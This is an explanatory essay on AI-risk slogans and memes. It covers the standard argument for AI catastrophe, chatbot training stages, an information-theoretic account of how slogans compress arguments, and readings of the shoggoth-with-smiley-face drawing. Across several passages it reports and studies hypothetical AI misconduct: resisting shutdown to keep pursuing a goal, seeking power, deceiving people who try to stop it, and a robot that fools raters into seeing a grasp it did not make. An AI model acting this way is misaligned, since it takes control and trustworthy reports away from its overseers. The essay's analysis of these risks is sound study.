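# Memes and slogans in AI alignment: what they keep, lose and add

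## The argument and the training process that the slogans refer to

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some people in the field think that failure could be catastrophic for humanity, and many outsiders first encounter their argument in a very short form. One example is a drawing of a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, holding up a small smiling mask, which represents a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Another is a sentence by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) about an AI that neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A third is p(doom), the probability, stated as a percentage, that a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity.

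All three are slogans in the broad sense of a short, fixed phrase, image or symbol that stands for a longer argument. The structure of that argument has been fairly stable since about 2008. To understand the monster, readers also need to know something about how companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

### The standard argument

Authors cut the argument into different numbers of pieces, but four steps carry most of it.

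1. Goals: training does not reliably give an AI system the goals that its developers intend.
2. Orthogonality: high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
3. Instrumental convergence: most final goals give a system reason to gather resources and to keep people from shutting it down.
4. Capability: a sufficiently capable system could succeed in this against human resistance.

The argument's conclusion is that if people build and deploy such a system, it may permanently take control of the future from humanity, and may kill everyone in the process.

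In a boat race that illustrates step 1, developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. The reward matched what the developers wanted only if the system also tried to finish the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, as Carlsmith (2021) describes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to find green arrows, and it would then go to the arrow even if someone moved it away from the exit.

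The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they grow to a catastrophic size, because many of the known examples come from very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can state the objection, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would act. Carlsmith argues that a capable system will probably understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it pursue that for its own sake. Alexander Turner makes the same point in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where an intelligent AI correctly predicts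 that humans would disapprove of its plan and carries it out anyway.

Step 2 got its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His plainest example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Being highly intelligent does not rule out having this goal. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that developers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

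There are two lines of dissent from Bostrom's thesis. Some moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths, hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover those truths and obey them. Olle Häggström explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that this hope requires three things: the truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Philosophers contest all three. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues instead from how language models are made. They learn human values from human text along with everything else, so they never acquire intelligence without those values. He also claims that any intelligence without such values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant options, since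 no physical computer could evaluate them all. The first claim, even if correct, would show only that Bostrom's thesis does not describe today's minds, while the thesis is about possible minds. The second would undercut the thesis itself, but it needs much more proof.

An OpenAI experiment illustrates step 3. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward only for staying unseen and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith, who cites the case, cautions that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. Bostrom extends the reasoning to survival: a system can do more for its goal next year if it still exists then, so it has a reason to keep running even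 if it places no value on its own existence. He avoids calling this a "drive", noting that people have no drive to file their tax returns but file them to avoid trouble.

Thorstad's main objection is to step 3. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So showing that power is useful to a system does not show that the system will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith had explained human restraint differently. Most people will never try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks people hold back partly because trying is hard, and it would be easier for a very capable system. Thorstad's objection then depends on whether the system has other values to hold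 it back, which returns the dispute to step 1. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in step 3 but thinks its predictive power is limited, because without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it predicts better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so step 3 is strongest where step 4 also holds.

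The usual comparison for step 4 is with chimpanzees, whose fate is in human hands because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people do shape the AI systems they build. The most direct opponents deny that the required machines are possible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that mathematics cannot model a system as complex as the human mind well enough for a computer to emulate it.

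The steps depend on one another. Step 1 supplies a mistaken goal, and step 2 is the reason not to expect greater intelligence alone to correct it. Step 3 explains why many different mistakes would lead to the same conflict with people, and step 4 explains why people might lose it. Carlsmith's version has six premises. It adds that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and it counts the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. He estimates the probability of each premise given the ones before it, then multiplies the six to get the probability of the conclusion. In April 2021 he put that probability at about 5% by 2070, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 at more than 10%.

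This chain of reasoning does not involve malice. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove a mathematical conjecture and converts the entire Earth into computing resources to improve its chances. The machine has nothing against people, but they are in the way and its goal gives their lives no weight. Yudkowsky included the claim that an AI need not hate you to hurt you in a list of theses that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the first thesis too full of jargon to judge.

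The developers need not intend harm either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies intended harms as misuse and reserves the term misalignment for harms that arise despite good intentions. A system that is indifferent to people could still act against them. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a system that plans how to reach its goal could deceive the people who want to stop it.

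### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a large neural network trained only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. It acquires a great deal of knowledge this way, but it continues text rather than answering questions. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang. It did this because, in the text a base model learns from, a quiz question is usually followed by another, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that base models also reproduce whatever else the text contains, including falsehoods and abuse.

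The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of instructions with good responses, often written by people they hire, and continue training the model on them. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from this new text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages, describes the outcome as a model that answers any query in the manner of an assistant. That assistant is a persona, a character that the model's output presents.

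Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards the answers that people prefer. It has three parts:

- People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
- Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
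- The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

This extra training had a large effect, although it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that had gone into the base model. OpenAI's first models of this kind, called InstructGPT, answered the moon question with a short account of people going to the moon. The company's human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had.

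RLHF also has a weakness that bears on step 1. The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert warns that a chatbot can be optimized too strongly for it. Carlsmith describes a robotic system that was trained on human ratings to grasp objects, but learned to move its hand so that it falsely appeared to the rater to be grasping them.

The monster drawing of 2022 and its labelled successor refer to these three stages, which no longer make up the whole process. Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and no human preference is needed. This stage has grown quickly. Lambert estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 5% of its total computing on the later training of its R1 model, and he expects the share to keep rising. He concludes that the idea that later training merely unlocks abilities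 the model already has fits methods with little later training better than it fits the largest current models.

### The word "meme"

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, as a gene passes from body to body by reproduction. He shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root for imitation, to get a single syllable that sounds a bit like "gene". His examples included tunes, catchphrases and fashions in clothes. As with genes, copies vary, and some variants spread better than others.

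Internet users later narrowed the word to jokes, captioned pictures and phrases that circulate online, and the way of copying changed with it. Dawkins had in mind something like mutation, whereas someone who redraws a picture or swaps its caption usually does so on purpose. Both senses survive in the common meaning, an image or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on. The best-known examples in the debate over AI, in order of date, are these:

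- 2008: Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, in a chapter for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2012: the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, which Bostrom used in *The Superintelligent Will* and which had circulated before.
- December 2022: the shoggoth with a smiley face, which a Twitter user drew a month after the launch of ChatGPT; Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, dates the version with a label for each training stage to February 2023.
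- 2023: p(doom), until then mostly shorthand among people who worried about AI, reaches the general press.
- 2025: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

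## How an argument is shortened into a phrase or an image

A text can be shortened without losing information. A zip file of a novel is much smaller than the novel, yet a computer can restore the text exactly from it. This is called lossless compression, and it is possible because text is partly predictable, so the file can omit whatever the decoder can work out. Lossy compression permanently discards information. A JPEG photograph, for example, omits fine detail that the eye hardly notices.

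In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon showed how much of a text a reader can fill in. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and supplied the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess, which left 40 letters. An identical twin of the guesser could restore the whole passage from this version by guessing the letter at each dash and reading the others, provided the twin was "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Two copies of a computer program meet that condition, and *LLMZip* (2023) uses a language model as the predictor for lossless text compression.

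A slogan resembles Shannon's reduced text. Only someone who has read the long argument can restore it from a few words. Shannon's text includes every letter that the twin would have guessed wrong, but a person using a slogan does not know where hearers will guess wrong. A hearer with a different background may therefore rebuild a different argument without noticing.

### Pointers and summaries

The same phrase can therefore serve as a pointer, which reminds hearers of an argument they already know, or as a summary, which tells hearers part of an argument they don't know.

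Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, makes the difference exact. The entropy of an unknown X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely options has about ten. Let A be the argument that a speaker has in mind, S the slogan and B the hearer's background knowledge. Then:

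- H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the argument that remains when a hearer has only the slogan.
- H(A|S,B) is the uncertainty that remains when the hearer has the slogan and the background knowledge.

A slogan is a pointer to the extent that it identifies the argument for hearers who have the relevant background knowledge but leaves other hearers unsure what the argument is. If H is uncertainty, A the argument, S the slogan and B the background knowledge, this means that H(A|S,B) is close to zero while H(A|S) is still large. A slogan is a summary to the extent that hearing it reduces uncertainty about the argument even without that background, so that H(A|S) is clearly lower than H(A).

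If a hearer knows 1,000 arguments and thinks the speaker equally likely to mean any of them, a slogan needs only about ten bits to pick out the right one. A newcomer needs the argument itself, which may take thousands of bits. On average, a phrase cannot remove more bits of uncertainty than it contains, and no wording can avoid this limit, which is a theorem. These quantities concern whether the hearer knows what the argument is, not whether it is sound.

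### A rough count in bits

Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per letter, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3, when the reader already knows roughly the previous 100 letters. Yudkowsky's full sentence about atoms has 114 characters, including spaces, so at one bit per character it carries about 114 bits. A 3,000-word exposition of the argument, at six characters per word, carries about 18,000 bits. On these figures, the sentence could give a newcomer at most about 0.6% of the information in the exposition.

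Assuming one bit for every character exaggerates the gap between the sentence and the exposition. By Shannon's figures, the first letter of a text carries about four bits, and the number falls as the reader sees more, so a short sentence read without context carries more than one bit a character. A long text probably carries less. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's guessing game with four language models, counting −log₂ p bits whenever a model had given probability p to the piece of text that came next. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds, but on general web text the bits per character kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. If the sentence carried two bits a character and the exposition half a bit, the exposition would hold about 40 times as much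 information as the sentence, instead of 158 times.

A larger problem is that the estimate counts wording. An author can put the same argument in many ways, and much of the 18,000 bits records the choice among them, along with examples, definitions and replies to objections. A list of the four steps takes about 380 characters, a little over three times the length of the atoms sentence. Cutting 3,000 words to that list removes most of the reasons for believing the steps, and cutting the list to the length of a slogan removes some of the steps too.

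The estimate also ignores memory, since a sentence takes almost no effort for someone who knows it by heart. Nor does it apply to pictures. A drawing's file can contain more bits than a long essay, though nearly all of them describe where the lines go.

### Ways of shortening

One way to shorten an argument is to leave some premises for the hearer to supply. Rhetoricians since Aristotle have called the result an enthymeme. In "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal", the hearer fills in the premise that all men are mortal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell shortens step 3 (instrumental convergence) this way when he remarks that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The hearer has to add that the robot would understand this, and that nothing else it cares about would outweigh this reason to stay alive. Thorstad's main objection to step 3 is to the second of these premises. An enthymeme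 works well when speaker and hearer agree on what is missing, but can otherwise hide the point in dispute.

An analogy explains one subject through relations that the hearer already knows from another. The psychologist Dedre Gentner described how this works in her 1983 theory of structure mapping. Her standard example is Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, which Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, also cite as the classic case of an analogy that works through an image. The sun is much heavier than the planets and attracts them, and they revolve around it. People apply these relations to the nucleus and the electrons, but not the fact that the sun is hot and yellow. Gentner held that people prefer to map connected systems of relations, especially causal ones, over isolated facts.

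The chimpanzee comparison for step 4 (capability) depends on this kind of mapping. The hearer is supposed to carry over the link between intelligence and control. Carlsmith's objection is in effect that the comparison lacks a second relation, since humans make AI systems but chimpanzees did not make humans. An analogy doesn't mark which relations to carry over, so the hearer has to judge. Pictures make this harder because an artist has to give a monster a particular look, while the relation it stands for may not be visible. A viewer may then take features such as the monster's teeth to be part of the argument and miss the relation.

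Some people replace the reasons with a number. Even when the number is a product of separate estimates, as Carlsmith's is, a listener can't recover the estimates from it, because many sets of estimates give the same product. Suppose one person is certain of steps 1 to 3 and gives step 4 a probability of 10%, while another is certain of steps 2 to 4 and gives step 1 (goals) 10%. Both get 10% overall, but the first expects AI systems to have the wrong goals and people to contain them, while the second expects the systems to mostly have the right goals. They would probably want different research and different laws.

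### What makes a phrase memorable

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, studied why some film lines are memorable. They took the scripts of about 1,000 films and counted a line as memorable if IMDb users had listed it as a memorable quote. Because a line can become famous for its scene or character, they paired each memorable sentence with another that the same character spoke nearby in the same film, with the same number of words, which gave about 2,200 pairs. People could often pick out the memorable line from its wording alone. Six volunteers, judging films they had not seen, chose the listed quote 78% of the time on average. About 11,300 people who later took an online version averaged 72%.

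The memorable lines used less common words. A statistical model of newspaper English assigned the memorable line a lower probability in about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The memorable lines' grammar was as ordinary as that of the other lines, or slightly more so. They were also more general, depending less on what had come before. When the two lines in a pair had different numbers of third-person pronouns, such as "he" and "they", the memorable one had fewer in 64% of cases. Memorable lines also tended to have fewer past-tense verbs.

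Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then looked at 431 advertising slogans and found them more general still, with about 15% of their verbs in the past tense, against 21% in the memorable film lines and 27% in the others. The evidence on word choice was weaker, with 56% of slogans closer to the memorable lines than to the rest. All these effects are modest, and a program that combined the wording features picked the memorable line in only 64% of pairs. The researchers matched the lines for length because they expected shorter ones to be easier to remember, so the study does not test whether brevity helps.

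A line is easy to reuse when it does not refer to its original setting, but if the line comes from an argument, the reader then doesn't see the premises. Yudkowsky's sentence "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." is in the present tense, addresses "you", and has no word that refers to the rest of his chapter.

Distinctive meaning also seems to make a sentence easier to remember. In the experiment behind *Context-sensitive features predict sentence memorability in the absence of memorable words*, 500 participants read a stream of sentences drawn from a set of 2,500 and had to recognise the repeats. On a memorability scale from 0 to 1, *To Words and Beyond* (2026) lists "Does olive oil work for tanning?" at 0.98 and "The weather was warm and dry" at 0.79. MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko told the McGovern Institute that a sentence with a common meaning shares features with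 many others in memory, which makes it harder to recognise with confidence. On this account, an odd idea, such as a machine that wants your atoms, should be easy to recognise again, though that is easier than repeating it accurately to someone else.

### "You get about five words"

The size of an audience, as well as memorability, may limit how long a message can be. In *You Get About Five Words*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, Ray Arnold (2019) argued that the more people someone wants to coordinate, the less that person can tell them. In Arnold's examples, two colleagues who talk for three hours every workday exchange about 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might all read a couple of books, a hundred might share several blog posts, and a thousand might share one. For thousands of people, the limit is about five words. Arnold warned at the top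 of the post that all the numbers were "made up and/or sketchily sourced".

The case that prompted him came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its organisers had written that the movement was "talent constrained", meaning that it lacked people with a few specific skills. Many readers took this to mean that it needed talented people in general, and were frustrated when their job applications failed.

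Arnold attributes the need for short messages to the limits of working memory, an explanation he repeated in a 2026 follow-up, *you get about how many words exactly*. People can hold only about four to seven items, or "chunks", in mind at once, and an inattentive listener gives a message a single moment of attention. The message must be shorter still if the listener wants to combine it with a point of their own. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *You Have About Five Words*, he put the limit at between two and seven words and warned that if authors do not shorten their own message, others will. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often uses the idea, tries to choose the short form himself, such as "Outside, social distance, wear mask" for his Covid advice.

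Several readers objected that large groups share far more than five words. One, who posts as Benquo, cited a group of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day and read an 80,000-word text together every year. Another cited Walmart, which coordinates 2.2 million people, and a third guessed that two active LessWrong members would have about 100,000 words of reading in common. Arnold replied that social pressure, hierarchy and training can carry long messages, but that somebody has to build them on purpose, and that a text everyone recites is hard to amend. In the follow-up he limited the claim to people who are not motivated to make an effort. He added that a writer can use the five words to persuade people to read more.

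Daniel Filan's review of the post asked why the number should be five instead of ten, and why the limit should apply at thousands of people instead of hundreds or millions. The post contains no data on either point, and Arnold calls the research on the size of working memory a bit unclear. The claim that messages shrink as audiences grow is more plausible than any particular number.

Filan also pointed out that a chunk can be much bigger than a word. This may be the most important objection, because it separates pointers from summaries. A comment under the follow-up gives the example of "yes in my backyard", a slogan for building more housing, which is a single chunk to people who know it. A few words can remind an audience of several full arguments it already knows, so the limit applies mainly to summaries for newcomers. Benquo's religious community fits this reading, since its members recite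 the text so often that a short quotation can remind them of a long passage.

### Kept, dropped and added

A simple comparison brings out how a slogan differs from the standard argument:

1. List the four steps: goals, orthogonality, instrumental convergence and capability.
2. Mark each step as kept or dropped. Count a step as kept only if a person new to the argument could state it after hearing or seeing the slogan. If the slogan takes a step for granted, count it as dropped, because the hearer would have to supply it.
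3. List what the slogan adds, whether a claim, an image or a feeling, that is not in the argument.

Arnold imagines someone saying "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML stands for machine learning), which others shorten to "AI will kill us" or "AI doom". The full sentence keeps step 4, since a newcomer would gather that such a system could overpower people, but it drops the other three steps. "ML-based" describes how developers build the system, but a newcomer would not learn from it that training can produce the wrong goals. The sentence also adds certainty by replacing the argument's "may" with "would". It makes death the only outcome, although the argument's conclusion includes a permanent loss of control that some people survive.

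"AI will kill us" keeps step 4, but it also suggests that any AI is dangerous, including the systems people use now. "AI doom" drops all four steps and suggests that people's choices can't change the outcome.

These marks describe a slogan used as a summary. But people who know the argument well can use even "AI doom" as a reminder of all four steps, and they may not notice that a newcomer hears only the conclusion.

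## The shoggoth with a smiley face: what the drawing claims

On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user named @lovetheusers wrote that humans can't accept the truth about GPT-3, so they had modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a black-and-white drawing of two monsters, each a mass of tentacles and eyes. The left one is labelled "GPT-3". The right one, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is its mirror image with a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle. RLHF is training that rewards answers people prefer, and OpenAI had used it as one stage in making ChatGPT, which had come out a month earlier.

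Since only the mask distinguishes the two figures, the drawing implies that RLHF gives the model a friendly appearance and leaves the rest of it alone. Taken literally, that is wrong. RLHF adjusts the numbers inside the network, so no separate part of a chatbot corresponds to the mask. A looser version is that the adjustment is shallow and most of what the network learned from text survives it. That may be true, and researchers can test it.

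@TetraspaceWest, who drew the monsters, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the shoggoth "represents something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand". The comparison did not necessarily imply that the model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable. The interview passage appears in *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

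@lovetheusers seems to have had a different idea. Goujon and Ricci connect the @lovetheusers post with the claim that GPT-3 is a mirror in which people see the humanity that wrote its training text. The drawing is compatible with both this view, in which the creature is monstrous because people are, and @TetraspaceWest's, in which it is monstrous because it is unlike people.

People had compared AI to shoggoths before the drawing. In 2015 researchers at Google developed a technique, later released as DeepDream, that exaggerated the patterns an image-recognition network had learned to detect so that people could see them. Photographs came out full of slug-like animals with too many eyes. When someone leaked one of these images to Reddit, a commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. Goujon and Ricci, who collected 1,271 posts linking shoggoths with AI, found that until December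 2022 the comparison mostly concerned how such images looked. @TetraspaceWest applied it to the model instead.

### Three later versions

Three changes to the drawing altered its meaning within about five weeks. The first, on 14 January 2023, gave the masked figure a speech bubble: "I simply exhibit the behaviors that were engineered into my programming by my creators." Know Your Meme, an online catalogue of memes, lists this version under the account of Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Goujon and Ricci read the bubble as an accusation that OpenAI's own choices caused the faults people blamed on ChatGPT.

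Another reading seems to fit Janus's views better. The words come from the masked figure and are the sort of thing trainers reward a chatbot for saying, so anyone who accepts the drawing has no reason to treat them as a report from the creature underneath. The first drawing had a mask but no statement that could be a lie, and the bubble added one that viewers could disbelieve.

On 26 January @TetraspaceWest posted a coloured version, with a greenish body and a bright yellow smiley, and called it the "astral codex ten edition". Astral Codex Ten is the newsletter of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had just published an essay that used the drawing. The colours make the mask stand out more but add no claim about training. According to Goujon and Ricci, people then widely copied and adapted this version.

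@anthrupad's version of 5 February is much more elaborate. Arrows connect three parts of the monster to three stages of training:

- "Unsupervised Learning", the stage that produces the base model, points to the creature's largest mouth.
- "Supervised Fine-tuning", the training on example answers, points to a pinkish human face.
- "RLHF (cherry on top)" points to the yellow smiley.

The cherry is a joking reference to a cake analogy that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used in 2016 to compare the amount of information available to three kinds of machine learning. Unsupervised learning was most of the cake, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. LeCun was arguing for unsupervised learning, and the analogy had nothing to do with safety.

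The labels turn the picture into a teaching diagram and correct an omission. The 2022 drawing went straight from the base model to RLHF, leaving out the training on example answers. The labels also add a claim about proportion, with a huge body, a small face and a tiny smiley. These sizes roughly matched the training effort at each stage in 2022. But a small amount of later training can change a model's answers a great deal, as it did with InstructGPT. Viewers can easily take the size of the smiley to mean that only a tiny part of the model is friendly, which the amount of training doesn't show.

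### "Simulators"

Janus published the essay "Simulators" on LessWrong in September 2022, before ChatGPT or the drawing existed. According to Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023), early alignment writers, who had no powerful AI systems to study, imagined three kinds: agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus claimed that a base model such as GPT-3 is none of these. It learned to continue text, and doing that well means writing as whatever author or character fits the text. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

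Alexander retells a case in which someone asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. An oracle would have given its best answer the first time. GPT instead continued the text it was given, which was first a text containing a question and then a text about a very clever AI.

Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. These laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but if the student fails, we blame the student's knowledge of the subject, not physics. In the same way, Janus attributes beliefs and goals to the characters the model produces, not to the model itself. These characters can disagree with one another or disappear when the scene changes.

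This affects two steps of the standard argument. A version of step 2 (orthogonality) holds for the characters, because a good enough predictor can simulate an agent with any goal. Step 3 (instrumental convergence) is doubtful for the model itself. While it learns to predict text, a model takes no actions and is not rewarded for the consequences of its output, so training gives it no reason to make its task easier or to prevent a shutdown. Alexander's example is a lost manuscript. A person predicting its wording might call a librarian at Oxford, but GPT would not try this, even if it could explain how to make the call.

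Janus's argument assumes that a model is trained only to predict text. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards results, so the argument is less reassuring about recent systems than about GPT-3.

Alexander then used the drawing to explain ChatGPT. The essay's first two headings are "The Maskless Shoggoth On The Left" and "The Masked Shoggoth On The Right". He had thought that RLHF stopped the model from being a simulator and turned it into something like an oracle or a genie. After reading the blogger Nostalgebraist, he came to think it was still a simulator, but one that trainers had rewarded and punished until it played only one character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. This character's claim to be a machine learning model happens to be true, but Alexander thinks the model would just as readily claim to be Darth Vader if trainers had rewarded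 that.

Alexander's view puts the danger in the mask, though a viewer of the drawing naturally looks for it in the monster. He saw little to worry about in a pure simulator and more in one that successfully simulates an agent, because the agent could have bad goals. For example, an assistant trained to be helpful might want to take over the world so that it could help people more effectively, including those who don't want help.

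The essay ends by weakening the contrast between the shoggoth and people. Alexander speculates that babies begin as prediction engines, and that their parents reward and punish them until they settle into a character that pleases others and come to think of it as themselves. He grants that the point of the analogy was to show how unlike humans GPT is, but he still finds "deep structural similarities."

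Before the drawing appeared, Janus had also objected to the idea of a creature behind the mask. "Simulators" grants that GPT role-plays but denies that this makes it a role-player, and Janus asked for a word that would not imply that anyone is behind the mask. People have since cited the essay for the opposite view. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats current models as masked shoggoths and infers that, since people only ever talk to the mask, they cannot know whether the shoggoth is "in agony or ecstasy". A commenter replied that this misreads Janus. The inference assumes that somebody is under the mask, and the essay gives no reason to think so.

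### Lovecraft's shoggoths

The monster's name comes from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel written in 1931 and published in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find a deserted city whose wall carvings record the history of the Old Ones, winged aliens who settled on Earth long before humans existed. The Old Ones bred the shoggoths as slaves, shapeless masses of living bubbles that could form whatever organs a job required. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnosis.

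The shoggoths gradually grew more intelligent and developed a "separate and occasionally stubborn volition" that did not always obey the Old Ones. They rebelled, and the Old Ones put the rebellion down. Much later, as the glaciers advanced, the Old Ones bred new shoggoths that could speak their language and set them to building a city under the sea. The explorers discover that shoggoths still live beneath the ruins and have killed the last of their makers. One chases the explorers through a tunnel, piping in the Old Ones' language, the only one it knows.

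*The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on Substack, points out that Lovecraft gives the revolt no motive. The revolt reads more like a malfunction than a conscious rebellion. The shoggoths also keep copying their makers long after destroying them, and carve crude imitations of their murals on the tunnel walls. This copying is a closer parallel to a language model, which learns its language from human text, than anything in the drawing.

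The novel is much closer to the standard argument about AI than the meme is. The makers build capable servants, lose control as the servants become more capable, and die as a result, none of which requires hatred. @TetraspaceWest's drawing uses none of these events. It has no makers or slaves, and the monster just stands there. The mask might correspond to the shoggoths' imitation, but Lovecraft's creatures imitate on their own, whereas the label "+ RLHF" implies that developers supplied the mask.

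The body in the drawing doesn't match Lovecraft's shoggoth, a shapeless mass of bubbles on which eyes continually form and dissolve. Goujon and Ricci traced the silhouette to Gl'bgolyb, a giant tentacled creature from Andrew Hussie's webcomic *Homestuck*, and the use of Microsoft Paint to the same comic. The drawing mainly took from the novel the idea of something that people cannot understand.

Viewers who know the novel can supply the missing events, and many would then arrive at something like steps 1 (goals) and 4 (capability). But because the Old Ones kept slaves, viewers could also see the revolt as a punishment, an idea that is not in the standard argument. The Substack essay expresses pity for the shoggoths, calls their creation the greatest injustice done to them, and concludes that people should try to make successors worth having. It is concerned with what humans owe to AI systems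 as well as what the systems might do to humans.

### "Masks all the way down"

In *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, posted in March 2023, the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI accepted that the drawing was an improvement on the naive belief that the AI is the friendly mask, but asked what evidence there is for a single coherent entity underneath. In the post's analogy, the model's characters are the shells in a shell game and its "real identity" is the ball. A swindler hides the ball under one of three shells and shuffles them, and the player loses because the ball is no longer under any of them. A large language model (LLM) can play a shoggoth if asked, but that performance is no more real than its performance as an assistant.

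Robert_AIZI suggested thinking of the model as a giant pile of masks, some good and some bad, with no true one among them. Great ability would not prove that there was a hidden mind behind them, because one mask could be superintelligent. The model could also use a different expert mask for each job, or combine the answers that many masks would give to the same question.

One reply, apparently from Ronny Fernandez, was that the shoggoth is the process that predicts the next piece of text, not one of the characters, and that anyone who wants to observe it should ignore the conversation and look at the probabilities the model assigns. He imagined an agent that enjoys moving little balls around exactly as the laws of physics require. Someone could arrange the balls so that they simulated an agent bent on conquering the ball world, or one that only wanted chocolate ice cream. The agent moving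 the balls would have the same goal in both cases, unrelated to the goal of either simulated agent.

Robert_AIZI found the example helpful but objected that training a model to predict text does not mean the finished model has prediction as its goal. The second objection was that even if it did, that would not show whether the system was safe, because accurate prediction is compatible with both a helpful assistant and a paperclip maximizer. Another participant noticed that "goal" was being used in two senses. A system can have a goal if its behaviour reliably produces some result, or, in a stronger sense, if it contains a representation of the result and steers towards it. People who talk about the shoggoth's goals often seem to mean the stronger sense, and that claim requires evidence about the network's insides.

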